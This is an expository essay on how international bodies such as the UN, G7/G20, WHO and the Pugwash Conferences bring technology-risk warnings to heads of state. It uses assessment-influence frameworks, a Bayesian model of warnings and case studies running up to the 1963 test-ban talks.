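# International Institutions That Command World Leaders' Attention on Emerging Technology Risks

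## What it means for an institution to command leaders' attention

Governments have set up many international bodies to address dangers that technology creates, from nuclear weapons and ozone-destroying chemicals to fossil-fuel emissions, engineered organisms, fragile financial systems and artificial intelligence (AI). Most of these bodies deal with ministers, diplomats and officials. A few have reached leaders in the strict sense, meaning heads of state and government. The difference matters because a president or prime minister can overrule a reluctant ministry and bargain directly with counterparts abroad.

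Getting a warning that far is hard, first because leaders have little time. Beckmann and Kaminski (2023), in *Speaking, Thinking, and Being President*, treat the shortage of time as a defining challenge of the modern American presidency. Using archival records from Jimmy Carter's first day in office to the end of Ronald Reagan's first term, they found that how a president does the job depends on who the president is. A new leader may therefore make no time for a subject that the previous leader made time for.

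Few leaders can check a technical claim themselves. The most common degrees among heads of government in the 50 largest economies are in law, political science and economics, according to a rough tally on Voronoi, a data graphics site. There are exceptions, such as Mexico's president, Claudia Sheinbaum, who has a doctorate in energy engineering. The people who warn leaders also usually have interests of their own. A company may play down the danger of its product, a ministry wants a bigger budget, and researchers need grants.

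National advisers can sort through some of this, and they may be enough for a danger that stays inside one country, but many technology risks cross borders. Rabitz (2023), in *Technology and International Institutions*, points out that an activity which harms some states often benefits others. A government that gains from the activity has a reason to understate the harm, and its neighbours know it. Clark, Mitchell and Cash (2006), in *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments*, describe a sceptical view, common among scholars of international relations, that policymakers distrust information from abroad because they believe other governments spread it to gain an advantage.

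A body that belongs to many governments can reduce that suspicion, though weaker countries may still see it as a tool of stronger ones. It can also make more facts available. Gathering data on a technology's risks costs money, and publishing the data can hurt a country's own industry, so each government would prefer that others go first. An international institution can require states to share their data, or at least give each state reason to expect that the others will share too. Governments are still reluctant to create such bodies, and Rabitz cites the fear of losing control over them as a major reason. He also thinks they cannot replace national regulation.

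### Four kinds of body

International bodies that deal with technology risks do four jobs. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, for example, assesses evidence by reviewing climate research. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities. The International Maritime Organization sets standards, including limits on air pollution from ships. The Group of Twenty (G20), a forum of large economies, convenes leaders.

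The kind of attention an institution can get depends on its job. A body that assesses evidence works mostly from existing research and produces scientific assessments, which are structured expert reviews written to inform governments. Clark and colleagues limited the term to public advice because they suspected that very different factors govern the influence of the private advice leaders get from their own staff. Inspectors can report facts about a named country that nobody else has, and these are harder for a leader to set aside than a literature review. Leaders mostly don't notice standards. Shipowners, engineers and port authorities put the pollution rules into practice, so the rules can make the air cleaner without any president hearing about them. A body that convenes leaders has direct access to them but has few scientists of its own, so it depends on others for its facts.

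Many institutions do more than one job. The Financial Stability Board, for instance, assesses dangers in the financial system and coordinates the work of standard-setters. What an institution can do depends on its mandate, the formal decision that creates it, sets its powers and establishes whom it reports to.

### Where leaders meet

Four forums hold much of the world's convening power, the ability to bring leaders or their representatives into one meeting on a chosen subject. Two belong to the United Nations (UN). The other two, the Group of Seven (G7) and the G20, are informal groups without a founding treaty.

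| Forum | Members | Who attends | What it can issue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UN General Assembly | All 193 UN member states | Ambassadors for most of the year; many leaders in September | Resolutions, which are mostly not binding |
| UN Security Council | 15 states, of which five are permanent and hold a veto | Ambassadors; ministers or leaders on special occasions | Decisions that can bind every UN member, including sanctions |
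| G7 | Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, with the European Union taking part | Leaders, at a yearly summit | Joint statements without legal force |
| G20 | 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union | Leaders, at a summit held regularly since 2008; finance ministers since 1999 | Joint statements without legal force |

Leaders routinely attend G7 and G20 summits, and an absence makes news. They come to the General Assembly mainly for the general debate, about a week of speeches with little debating. The United Nations counted 83 heads of state and 41 heads of government among the speakers in 2025. In 2026 the combined total was 113, according to *第81届联合国大会一般性辩论闭幕* (Shang, 2026), a Chinese news agency report on the close of the debate.

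Far fewer leaders attend Security Council meetings, but the Council's power to impose sanctions gives weight to a referral, in which a technical body formally passes a case to a political one.

### Credibility, salience and legitimacy

An institution can get its report to a leader and still have no effect. The standard terms for explaining why come from a group of researchers, including William Clark, Ronald Mitchell, David Cash and Nancy Dickson, who compared environmental assessments over several years. They concluded that the process of making an assessment mattered more than the printed report, and that getting the science right was only one of three conditions for influence. Before their early case studies changed their minds, they had expected the content of the reports and the links between their writers and users to explain most of the difference between influential and ignored assessments.

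*Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) develops the three conditions from a simple case in which one scientist advises one decision maker. The advice is salient if it is relevant to a decision the recipient faces now. Even excellent work can lack salience because it answers a question that doesn't bear on any such decision, comes at the wrong time or uses the wrong scale. A farmer who needs to know when the rain will start gets little from a forecast of the season's total rainfall.

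When two scientists contradict each other, a decision maker must choose whom to believe. That choice depends on credibility, which is an audience's belief that an institution's factual claims are accurate and not distorted by its interests. Since most people cannot test the claims, they rely on indirect signs, such as who took part in the work or whether the institution has been right before.

When decision makers have different interests, it matters who framed the question and whose concerns were heard. An institution has legitimacy when its audience believes that its origins and working methods are fair and take the audience's own concerns into account. *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003) concludes that efforts to put science to use are more likely to work when they increase salience, credibility and legitimacy at the same time.

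That is difficult because strengthening one quality can weaken another. If officials help choose the questions, the answers become more useful to them, but outsiders may suspect that politics has shaped the science. Shutting officials out protects the science but risks producing a report that nobody needs. Strength in two qualities also does not make up for failure in the third. Cash and colleagues cite the Global Biodiversity Assessment, a scientific review whose main audience was the governments in the biodiversity treaty. Those governments had little interest in its scientists' questions and largely ignored it.

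All three qualities are judgements that audiences make, which is why Clark, Mitchell and colleagues (2002), in *Information as Influence*, call them "attributions". The same report can therefore be credible in one capital and suspect in another. In a chapter of the 2006 book, for example, Frank Biermann asks why global reports on the climate and on biodiversity carried far less weight in India than in richer countries. According to Cash and colleagues, such gaps can arise because assessments often leave out the concerns of developing countries, and people there may then disregard even findings that they consider relevant and accurate. People are also more likely to find a source credible when others already do, so a reputation won in a few capitals can spread.

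Specialists make these judgements too. *When “Good Evidence” Is Not Enough*, a study of malaria policy at the World Health Organization, found that technically strong evidence was not enough by itself to secure agreement on two preventive treatments. The evidence also had to be relevant to the policy question, and the experts cared whether the process was fair.

It is less certain how far the scheme applies to presidents. The nine case studies in the 2006 book follow treaty negotiators, national governments, coastal planners and farmers, all on environmental or resource questions. Clark and colleagues meant them to explore propositions rather than test hypotheses, and they regard the three qualities as necessary but not sufficient for influence. *Salience, Credibility and Legitimacy in a Rapidly Shifting World* (Cash and Belloy, 2020) examined whether the scheme still worked in a "post-truth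 world" and found only tentative support for it. Other scholars have objected more directly to parts of the scheme. It is still very useful for naming the ways a warning can fail.

### Hearing, speaking, committing and changing policy

"Attention" can mean at least four things: a leader hears of a risk, speaks about it, commits to something, or changes policy. A successful summit can produce the first three in one afternoon, which is probably why people confuse them. The four don't always happen together or in that order. For example, regulators can adopt a standard for ship engines that no leader has heard of, and a leader can talk about a danger for years without the law changing.

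Hearing is the hardest of the four to observe. The usual evidence is attendance at a summit on the subject, since a leader who travels to a meeting on AI has presumably been briefed on it. But leaders also go to summits to see each other, and attendance records miss what they learn at home. American presidents since Franklin Roosevelt have kept a daily diary, which John Woolley of the American Presidency Project, in Live Science's *What does the president do all day?*, describes as much more detailed than the schedule released to the press. Such a diary can show that a scientist was in the president's office on a given morning, but not what the president learned from the conversation. Beckmann and Kaminski also note that much of a president's work stays hidden from public view.

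Mentions in speeches are an easily counted sign of leaders' attention. In September 2026, 128 of the 194 delegations in the UN general debate raised AI, up from five four years earlier. Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026) reports these figures from the closing remarks of the General Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman. More delegations spoke about AI than about climate change or human rights. The Digital Watch Observatory, which follows digital policy, found AI in 39 speeches in 2023, so the rise looks real even if the two counts followed different rules.

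However, only 113 of the 194 speakers were leaders. The other 81 delegations sent someone else, so the number of leaders who mentioned AI could be anywhere from 47 to 113. Mentioning AI also takes little effort, and a mention need not be a warning. By Rahman's account, speakers dwelt on AI's promise for public services and science as well as on its risks. In 2023, digital subjects of every kind made up only 2.51% of the language in the speeches. Reaching Critical Will's *UNGA Disarmament Index 2025* (2025) allows a closer reading, since it lists every reference to disarmament, militarism and war in that year's debate by country, but it still records only what speakers said, not what they did afterwards. Global Issues' *The Takeaway Day 6* (2026) reports that Rahman closed the 2026 debate with a plea to turn words into action.

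The main public record of leaders' commitments is the communiqué, the joint statement that governments issue at the end of a summit. Counting its promises is a start, but they vary greatly in weight. Rabitz grades what international institutions do about a technology by scope and depth, and the same test works on a communiqué. Scope is how much of the technology and its effects the text covers. Depth is how precise and binding the text is, and whether it is backed by any help or checking. A pledge to "work together on AI" would have very wide scope and almost no depth. Communiqués also don't show which leaders wanted what. Officials negotiate most of the wording before the leaders arrive, so a strong paragraph may reflect a diplomat's persistence more than a president's conviction. A promise that one government makes alone, or in private, will not appear there.

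Statutes, ratified treaties and budget lines are the most concrete evidence of leaders' attention, but they can take years to appear, and it is hard to show that an institution caused them. Clark and colleagues at first defined influence as getting governments to adopt policies they would not otherwise have adopted, then widened the definition because it missed too much. An assessment may first change who takes part in an argument, or what they believe is at stake. Laws may follow only years later, so anyone who counted them too early would conclude that the assessment had failed.

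The same count can also give a body credit it has not earned. In a chapter of the 2006 book, Stacy VanDeveer describes how scientific assessments of acid rain gained influence over time in Central and Eastern Europe. VanDeveer attributes this largely to changes in the surrounding politics, and much less to changes in the assessments.

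## Why leaders believe some warnings and ignore others

A leader who hears a warning and does nothing may be making a sensible choice. In a simple model from probability theory, a leader starts with a rough estimate of a danger, revises it when a warning arrives, and acts only if the new estimate is high enough. Leaders don't actually do this arithmetic, but the model helps separate several reasons for inaction that look the same from the outside.

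### The arithmetic of a warning

Statisticians call the starting estimate a prior belief. A leader who thinks a new danger has a 5% chance of being severe would expect 50 of 1,000 similar dangers to be severe and 950 to be mild.

The leader also needs a threshold for acting, because action takes money and political effort even if the danger proves mild. Acting is worthwhile only when the probability of a severe outcome is higher than the cost of acting divided by the loss it would avoid. If a measure costs $1 billion and would prevent a $10 billion loss, the threshold is 10%, so a leader who puts the probability at 5% does nothing.

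How much a warning should change the leader's belief depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the share of severe cases in which the institution warns divided by the share of mild cases in which it warns. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief, the new odds equal the old odds times this ratio. A belief of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, and the 10% threshold means odds of 1 to 9. This leader will therefore act only on a warning with a ratio above 19/9, or about 2.1.

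The table compares three imaginary bodies over the same 1,000 dangers.

| | Eager body | Selective body | Reluctant body |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warns in severe cases | 90% | 70% | 40% |
| Warns in mild cases | 45% | 7% | 2% |
| Likelihood ratio | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| Leader's belief after a warning | about 9.5% | about 34% | about 51% |
| Severe cases missed, out of 50 | 5 | 15 | 30 |
| False alarms, out of 950 mild cases | about 428 | about 67 | 19 |

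The eager body warns about almost every danger that proves severe, but the leader is still right to ignore it because it gives more than 400 false alarms (warnings about dangers that prove mild) alongside its 45 correct warnings. The reluctant body is the most convincing of the three, but it also has the most misses, giving no warning about most of the dangers that prove severe.

A more convincing body can be less useful to a leader. With no advice, the leader in this example would lose $500 billion to 50 disasters at $10 billion each. Acting on every warning from the reluctant body would cut the total to $339 billion, including the cost of acting and the losses from disasters it missed. The selective body's warnings each deserve less belief, but acting on all of them would cut the total to about $252 billion. The reluctant body is more useful only when acting costs more than about a quarter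 of the loss it prevents.

In practice, a leader has to guess whether an institution is eager or selective about issuing warnings. Suppose a new institution seems equally likely to be either. Its first warning raises the leader's belief that the danger is serious to about 14%, so the leader acts. If the danger proves mild, the leader should now think it 87% likely that the institution is eager. A second warning still raises the leader's belief in serious danger to just over 10%. If that warning is also a false alarm, a third raises it to only 9.7% and the leader does not act, even if the institution was selective all along. Two false alarms in a row would not take much bad luck, since about two in three of a selective institution's warnings are false alarms.

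The record of past warnings is also hard to learn from. When a leader acts on a correct warning and the action works, little happens, and the public may conclude that the danger was never serious.

### Advisers with interests of their own

So far the three bodies have differed only in how readily they warn. Real advisers also have their own interests, which a leader has to take into account. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes how much an adviser with a stake in the decision can communicate when making a claim carries no direct penalty and nobody can check it.

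In their worked example, the severity of a danger lies anywhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The leader wants a response that matches the severity, while the adviser, who knows the severity, wants one that is larger by a fixed amount. The adviser would exaggerate if the leader took exact reports at face value, so the leader discounts them and they become worthless. Rough categories can still be informative. If the adviser wants a response larger by 0.02, up to five categories are possible. At 0.1 there are only two, "low" for anything below 0.3 and "high" for everything above it. At 0.25 or more, the leader can learn nothing from the adviser. An adviser known to favour strong action can therefore be left with one word for both moderate and catastrophic dangers.

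In models where lying carries no penalty, talk is generally more informative when the two sides' aims are closer. The no-penalty assumption is too pessimistic for an institution that publishes its data and could damage its reputation by lying.

A biased adviser can still be very helpful. *The value of biased information* (Calvert 1985) developed the classic argument, and *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers 1998) applied it to foreign policy. An adviser who nearly always supports a proposal tells the leader little by supporting it again, but that adviser's opposition is stronger evidence against the proposal than a neutral adviser's would be. The reluctant body in the table is an adviser of this kind. If a trade association for chemical makers warned that one of its members' products was dangerous, a leader would have good reason to believe it, but could not infer from its silence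 about the other products that they were safe.

Consulting more advisers does not always help a leader. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader who can consult a politically aligned adviser, a better-informed but more biased one, or both. As the informed adviser's bias grows, the leader may do better to stop consulting the aligned adviser, because this keeps the informed one truthful. If the bias grows further, the leader drops the informed adviser.

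Bias also matters when many governments speak together. Thompson's article *Coercion Through IOs* (2006) asks why powerful states seek approval from international organisations before using force, when they could act alone and keep more control. Thompson argues that approval gives other countries information. Foreign leaders learn that the state accepts some limits on its aims, and foreign publics, who know little about the dispute, can use the approval as a shortcut for judging whether force is justified. Both effects depend on who belongs to the organisation. A coalition of like-minded allies would have approved anyway, so its support reveals little. The UN Security Council's members have diverse interests and are roughly representative of the wider world, so their approval is more informative.

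In *Audience Beliefs and International Organization Legitimacy*, Chapman (2009) tested part of this idea on American public opinion from 1946 to 2001. Presidents' approval ratings moved more at the start of a military dispute when the Security Council had passed a supportive resolution and its veto-holding members had foreign policy preferences further from those of the United States. This evidence concerns voters and wars, but it seems reasonable to expect something similar of a scientific panel. Agreement between experts from countries that sell a technology and experts from countries that only bear its risks should be hard to dismiss. However, such a panel will agree less often, so it may miss more of the real risks.

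### Where the assumptions fail

If two selective bodies make their mistakes independently, their warnings have a combined likelihood ratio of 100 and should raise the leader's belief from 5% to 84%. If the second body has merely repeated the first one's findings, the leader's belief should stay at the 34% justified by the first warning. International assessments often draw on the same studies, computer models and experts, so their agreement is usually weaker evidence than the number of reports suggests.

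It also assumes that the leader knows how often each body warns in severe and in mild cases. Weather forecasters have thousands of past forecasts to check, but nobody has a comparable record for engineered organisms or advanced AI, so a leader can only guess at these rates. The prior belief is equally hard to estimate when a danger has no precedent, and the result depends heavily on it. If the prior were 0.1% instead of 5%, the selective body's warning would raise it to only 1%.

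Finally, the model assumes that the leader wants the truth and counts the whole loss. Calvert showed that, under some reasonable conditions, even a rational decision maker should favour sources that support an existing leaning. Leaders may also count only part of the damage, because the rest will fall on other countries or on their successors. A leader who counts a quarter of the $10 billion loss has a threshold of 40% instead of 10%. The selective body's warning now falls below the threshold, even though the leader believes it as much as before. Better evidence might not help much then, because the obstacle is the leader's incentives.

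### The World Health Organization's alarms

The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, is a good test because it has issued the same formal warning about dangers that turned out very differently. Under the International Health Regulations, a treaty, its director-general can declare a "public health emergency of international concern" after consulting a committee of outside experts.

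WHO first used this power in April 2009, for a new strain of H1N1 influenza known as swine flu, and declared a pandemic on 11 June. The outbreak was much milder than many governments had feared, and millions of doses of vaccine went unused. In its resolution *Handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (2010), the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, made up of members of European national parliaments, accused WHO of having "vastly overestimated" the danger, wasting public money and causing needless fear. The parliamentarians suspected drug companies of influencing the decisions and objected that WHO would not publish the names and interests of its expert advisers. They also feared that the loss of confidence might be disastrous in a worse pandemic, as in the example of repeated false alarms.

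A committee of outside experts that WHO had asked to review its performance largely rejected the charge of exaggeration, according to CIDRAP News' *Pandemic review committee defends WHO response* (2011). It found "no evidence of malfeasance", according to press accounts summarised by KFF, a health policy organisation. But it also found that WHO had managed its advisers' conflicts of interest badly and had no consistent measure of a pandemic's severity. The committee criticised the secrecy about the advisers and called WHO's system of pandemic phases "needlessly complex" (AP, 2011).

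Much of the quarrel arose because a measure of severity was missing. WHO was right that a new virus had spread around the world, but many people took "pandemic" to mean that it would also kill on a large scale. On that reading, WHO had raised a false alarm. The word covered too wide a range of outcomes, like "high" in Crawford and Sobel's example, though its vagueness can be explained without a hidden motive.

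In September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, an independent group that WHO and the World Bank had set up, published *A World at Risk*, which described the threat of a fast-moving respiratory pandemic that could kill 50 to 80 million people. COVID-19 appeared within months. The Board had not predicted an outbreak that winter, although the timing makes its report look like an ignored prophecy. A group whose job is to find gaps in preparedness would probably have published a worrying report in any year, so the report was little evidence that a pandemic was near.

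It was still a good reason to prepare, because preparing costs much less than a pandemic and experts widely expected another one at some point. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *COVID-19* (2021) found that governments had failed to act on years of such warnings. WHO had set up the panel at its member states' request, led by two former leaders, Helen Clark of New Zealand and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf of Liberia. Leaders had probably accepted that a pandemic would come one day but put other business first.

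WHO declared an international emergency over COVID-19 on 30 January 2020. The panel judged that the procedures leading up to the declaration had been much too slow, given that doctors in Wuhan had noticed unusual pneumonia cases in late December. It also called February 2020 a lost month, in an announcement carried by PreventionWeb. Too many governments took a "wait and see" approach that month when, in the panel's view, aggressive containment could have prevented a global pandemic.

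The memory of 2009 may have contributed. COVID-19 was the sixth emergency of this kind, and the previous five had done little damage in most countries. WHO also advised at the time against restricting travel and trade, so it raised the alarm without demanding drastic measures. Yet some governments acted at once. Harvard Gazette's *Experts urge global reform before deadlier pandemic emerges* (2021) reports that the panel cited those countries' low death tolls as evidence that the pandemic had been preventable.

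That comparison is suggestive, but several of the early movers had recent experience of dangerous coronaviruses, and some were islands that could close their borders easily. Still, the variation in responses makes it hard to blame WHO's reputation alone. Every government received the same declaration from the same institution, so the differences must owe a lot to what leaders already believed, what they could do and how they weighed the drawbacks of acting.

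To address part of the problem, WHO's member states amended the International Health Regulations in 2024 to add a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency". The change took effect for most of them in September 2025. The new level applies to a communicable disease that is spreading widely, or is at high risk of doing so, and that threatens to overwhelm health systems and cause substantial social and economic disruption.

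A second level of alarm could help, as the example of the three imaginary bodies shows. Suppose the selective body gives its top alarm in 40% of severe cases and 2% of mild ones, and a lower alarm in a further 30% and 5%. The top alarm lifts the leader's belief to 51%, as the reluctant body's warning did, and the lower one lifts it to 24%. The institution becomes more convincing in the worst cases without missing any more of them. This works only if it keeps the top level for those cases. That takes some courage, because an official who holds back the top alarm and turns out to be wrong will get the blame.

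The Independent Panel's other remedy was a Global Health Threats Council made up of heads of state and government. Members of the panel wrote in Think Global Health that a UN General Assembly resolution would create the council to maintain political commitment and hold governments to account. The council might keep pandemics on leaders' agendas between outbreaks, though it would not make WHO's findings more accurate. Leaders' lack of attention between outbreaks seems to have been the larger failure before 2020. The members also noted that a similar proposal after the West African Ebola outbreak was never carried out. The UN declaration on pandemics that leaders and ministers adopted in 2023 did not set up the council.

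### Evidence from mayors and wars

There is some direct evidence on whether information changes what politicians do. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports the best experiment, which was run in Brazil with a national association of municipalities. The researchers randomly invited 881 of the 1,818 mayors attending a convention to a 45-minute session about research on tax reminder letters. Studies had found that these letters, which are cheap and simple to send, persuade more people to pay on time. About 38% of the invited mayors came.

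The researchers telephoned municipal officials 15 to 24 months later. In the comparison group, 31.7% of municipalities used reminder letters. Attending the session raised that share by an estimated 10.3 percentage points. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 21 points, but an effect near the middle of that range would be large for a 45-minute session. Hjort and colleagues could not rule out that some mayors simply learned that the letters existed, or that a recommendation without any research would have worked as well.

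A second experiment tested how 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors, revised their beliefs. The officials estimated the effect of an early childhood programme, and many then learned the result of a real study. Those who did moved their estimates a little under a third of the way towards the result on average, though about a quarter did not move at all. They gave bad news about the programme as much weight as good news. They gave larger studies more weight, but far less than the model implies. One study had almost 11 times as many participants as another, and the officials gave it less than twice the weight. If national leaders are similar, they will tell strong evidence from weak, but an institution that doubles the quality of its evidence should expect much less than double the influence.

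Hjort and colleagues compare mayors to heads of state because voters elect them directly and they hold considerable power. The comparison is partly fair, but a mayor can order reminder letters without negotiating with another country or overcoming an industry's opposition, and the information came through an organisation that the mayors already trusted. The experiment shows that ignorance can hold back a cheap and uncontroversial policy. It provides little evidence about expensive ones, as Hjort and colleagues acknowledge.

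Warnings about war are closer to the problems national leaders face. *Warning about War* (2019), by Meyer, De Franco and Otto, examines warnings before the violence in Rwanda, Darfur, Georgia and Ukraine, and how three governments and three international organisations received them. King's College London's *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded?* (2019) describes how the project began. After a disaster, people often say that good warnings were available but leaders lacked the will to act, and Meyer wondered whether the warnings had really been so good.

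Leaders who appear to have ignored a warning often never received a clear one. The 2019 book chapter *When Are Warnings Heeded and What Can Warners Do?* found that earlier studies had counted too many documents as warnings. Most analyses of foreign crises either were not presented as warnings or hedged the message so heavily that a busy reader could miss it. A leader cannot revise a belief in response to a warning that looks like a routine report. Scientific bodies face the same problem because careful scientists hedge by habit.

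The researchers attribute most of the variation to six factors. Two fit the model fairly well: the difficulty of diagnosing the conflict, and the ability and credibility of the officials giving the warning. The others were the involvement of a few highly credible outsiders, the leader's political stake in the country, other business competing for attention, and existing policy preferences. The last three concern the leader's situation more than the quality of the warning.

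*Explaining Differences in Persuasiveness*, the chapter on Georgia, offers a useful comparison because European governments received both sets of warnings about the same region in the same year. Warnings about Abkhazia, one of Georgia's separatist territories, had some success. A few months later, warnings about South Ossetia largely failed to prevent a war. Governments differed in whom they believed, partly because of the warners' track records and partly because they suspected some of national bias. *What Makes Individual Officials Persuasive Warners?* credits two senior officials with getting their warnings about Darfur heard. They were Andrew Natsios, who ran the American aid agency, and Mukesh Kapila, the UN's senior humanitarian official in Sudan. Their credibility was necessary but not always enough, and they also had to try repeatedly, use unusual channels and take some risk with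 their careers.

These findings probably carry over to technology better than the Brazilian ones do, because they involve foreign information, national governments and high-stakes decisions. But a war has visible armies and a short timetable, while harm from a technology may build up over decades, and the companies that profit from it can dispute the evidence. The researchers also chose governments and organisations that had publicly committed themselves to preventing conflict. Few governments had made a similar commitment on engineered organisms, for example, so they are likely to be less receptive to warnings about them.

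### Waiting for the disaster

The American political scientist John Kingdon offered a rival explanation in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), based on interviews with people working on health and transport policy in Washington. He argued that governments always face more problems than they can handle, and that evidence alone rarely decides which ones get attention. Problems, proposed solutions and political conditions develop largely separately, but occasionally come together in a "policy window", a short period when change is possible. A window can open after a "focusing event", a sudden and visible event that pushes a known problem onto leaders' agendas. Kingdon thought such events seldom have this effect alone. They usually strengthen an existing concern or need a second event to confirm them.

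People who work on new technologies describe something similar. For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed 16 people involved in governing AI or biotechnology, from governments, international bodies, civil society and companies. Several thought that better safeguards would have to wait for a sizeable disaster. The sample was small and included no leaders, and the interviews ran into 2020, so the COVID-19 pandemic may have influenced some answers.

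The two explanations are hard to tell apart because a disaster is also evidence. A leader who ignores a warning and then reacts to an outbreak may be responding to much stronger evidence. The explanations are easier to distinguish when an event adds little to what experts know. COVID-19 hardly changed the scientific case that severe pandemics happen, yet it turned pandemic preparedness from a specialist concern into a subject for presidents, which favours Kingdon's explanation. The governments that moved in January 2020, before they had many cases at home, fit the information model better, although an earlier epidemic may have been the focusing event for some of them.

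If Kingdon is right, an institution may have its best chance of influence just after a disaster, and it should have a proposal ready. The Independent Panel understood this. At the event the Harvard Gazette covered, one of its speakers called COVID-19 the "Chernobyl moment" of the century and spoke of creating political will, but the panel did not get the leaders' council it wanted.

### Trouble with the three-part scheme

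The WHO case also illustrates a criticism that Ulrich Heink and colleagues made in 2015. They argued that credibility, salience (which they call relevance) and legitimacy are vague ideas that can conflict with each other.

The secrecy about WHO's advisers in 2009 shows how vague the line between legitimacy and credibility is. Critics thought it unfair that they could not see who was advising the agency, which is a complaint about legitimacy. For the same reason, they doubted that the pandemic was as dangerous as WHO had suggested, which is a complaint about credibility. Two researchers could agree on all the facts of this episode and still disagree about which quality had failed. The information model is more precise about credibility, which it measures by how often an institution warns in severe cases and in mild ones, but it has no equivalent measure for legitimacy.

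In the same episode, WHO said it had withheld the names to protect its experts from outside pressure. Secrecy might have made their advice more accurate, but it made the process look less fair and eventually damaged trust in the advice too. The three-part scheme can describe this problem after the fact, but WHO could not have used it in 2009 to decide how much pressure on its experts was worth accepting in exchange for openness.

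## Scientists without an official mandate: Pugwash and the mirror-life warning

WHO declares emergencies under a treaty that its member states have accepted, but some of the best-known warnings about technology have come from scientists with no official mandate. The most successful such group is probably the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, which began in 1957 as a meeting of scientists from both sides of the Cold War. Its admirers credit it with a part in two nuclear treaties.

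### From a manifesto to a fishing village

In March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in the Pacific, and it exploded with much more force than its designers expected. Fallout landed on a Japanese fishing boat outside the danger zone, sickened the crew and killed one of them. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist in London who had left the American atomic bomb project in 1944, worked out that the bomb's design produced far more fallout than US officials admitted. He told the philosopher Bertrand Russell about this, and Russell drafted a warning and asked eminent scientists to sign it. Albert Einstein signed shortly before his death in April 1955.

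Russell read out the Russell–Einstein Manifesto in London on 9 July 1955. Its eleven signatories, ten of whom had won a Nobel Prize or would later win one, warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race and called on scientists to meet and discuss how to prevent it. As Rotblat recalls in *The Early Days of Pugwash* (2001), Russell cared even more about political balance than about Nobel Prizes, but he found only one signatory from a communist country, the Polish physicist Leopold Infeld.

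The meeting took another two years to arrange. McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest* describes political balance as the organisers' most perplexing problem. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, offered to host it in New Delhi, but Russell cancelled the plan after the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising of 1956. The organisers then accepted an offer from Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American steel magnate, to pay for a meeting at his house in Pugwash, a fishing village in Nova Scotia. Twenty-two scientists from ten countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and China, met there in July 1957. About 70% were physicists, and several had worked on the American bomb. The participants agreed to set up a permanent organisation, although Rotblat had thought the meeting would probably break up in disagreement.

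Eaton's money soon became a problem because he was friendly with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and many Americans saw his campaigning as pro-Soviet. The organisers cut their ties with him, which made Pugwash more credible in the West but much poorer. Karnofsky (2019), in *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*, reports that its American branch wanted $50,000 for 1963 and took in only $21,000 the following year. During the 1960s the host country's science academy usually paid for the annual conference, and in communist countries the academy was an arm of the state.

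Participants spoke only for themselves. They met in private but published a statement after each conference. These rules let a scientist try out an idea without committing a government to it, or give up an official position without embarrassing anyone. Leo Szilard, another physicist from the bomb project, valued the conversations outside the formal sessions most. In an account he drafted the next month, later printed as *Leo Szilard*, he explained that a listener's expression could show approval or doubt, so nobody had to answer in words.

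### The route to leaders

Pugwash sent its proceedings to heads of state, and in the 1960s some of them sent messages of support to the annual conference. The participants' positions outside Pugwash mattered more than this correspondence. According to Rotblat, the Soviet Academy of Sciences wanted its delegates to match the Westerners in standing, so it sent some of its best scientists, who also had influence with Soviet decision-makers. On the American side, Jerome Wiesner attended the 1960 conference in Moscow and became President Kennedy's science adviser a few weeks later.

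An idea could therefore pass from an American physicist to a Soviet one, and from there to the Soviet leadership. Officials heard it from a compatriot they already knew, which helped with the distrust of foreign information that Clark and colleagues described. Rotblat said in 1967 that Pugwash was a channel in which "ideas could be ventilated before they were taken up officially", a remark that Kraft, Nehring and Sachse quote in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (2018).

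The Soviet authorities, however, decided which scientists could travel and kept watch on them, and at least one member of the delegation was a KGB agent. In 1960 Alexander Topchiev, who led the Soviet group, formally asked Pugwash to send delegates to a disarmament congress in Moscow. Rotblat opposed this because he thought the congress was propaganda and that taking part would discredit Pugwash in the West. After Rotblat won the argument, Topchiev thanked him privately. If Rotblat's account is right, a Soviet delegate's official statements might not reflect his own views.

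American scientists had more freedom, but it was not complete. Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019), in *Article Review Forum No. 852*, note that some kept in close touch with the White House, partly to show their Soviet counterparts that they were worth talking to. In the early 1960s, the State Department barred members of one arms control advisory board from pursuing two-way contacts with Soviet scientists through Pugwash.

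Government control weakened the claim that the delegates were private individuals, but it probably meant that information reached leaders more reliably. A government that chooses its delegates and questions them afterwards will learn what the other side told them.

### Sealed boxes and the 1963 test ban

By 1962 the main obstacle to a ban on all nuclear tests was detecting underground explosions, which can look like earthquakes on a seismograph. The United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, but the Soviet Union regarded such visits as a cover for spying. Leaders already had official scientific advice on the problem. In 1958 Khrushchev, President Eisenhower and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had agreed to sponsor a conference of experts in Geneva on detecting tests, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington.

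In September 1962, at the Pugwash conference in London, three American and three Soviet scientists proposed a large network of automatic seismic stations. Each would have a sealed box that recorded tremors. The host country would periodically hand over the boxes to an international authority, which would check them for tampering and analyse the records. With better data, the authority would need to request very few inspections. The Federation of American Scientists' *Newsletter* (1962) reported repeated signs of official Soviet interest within two months, but also American doubts about whether anyone could make the boxes tamper-proof.

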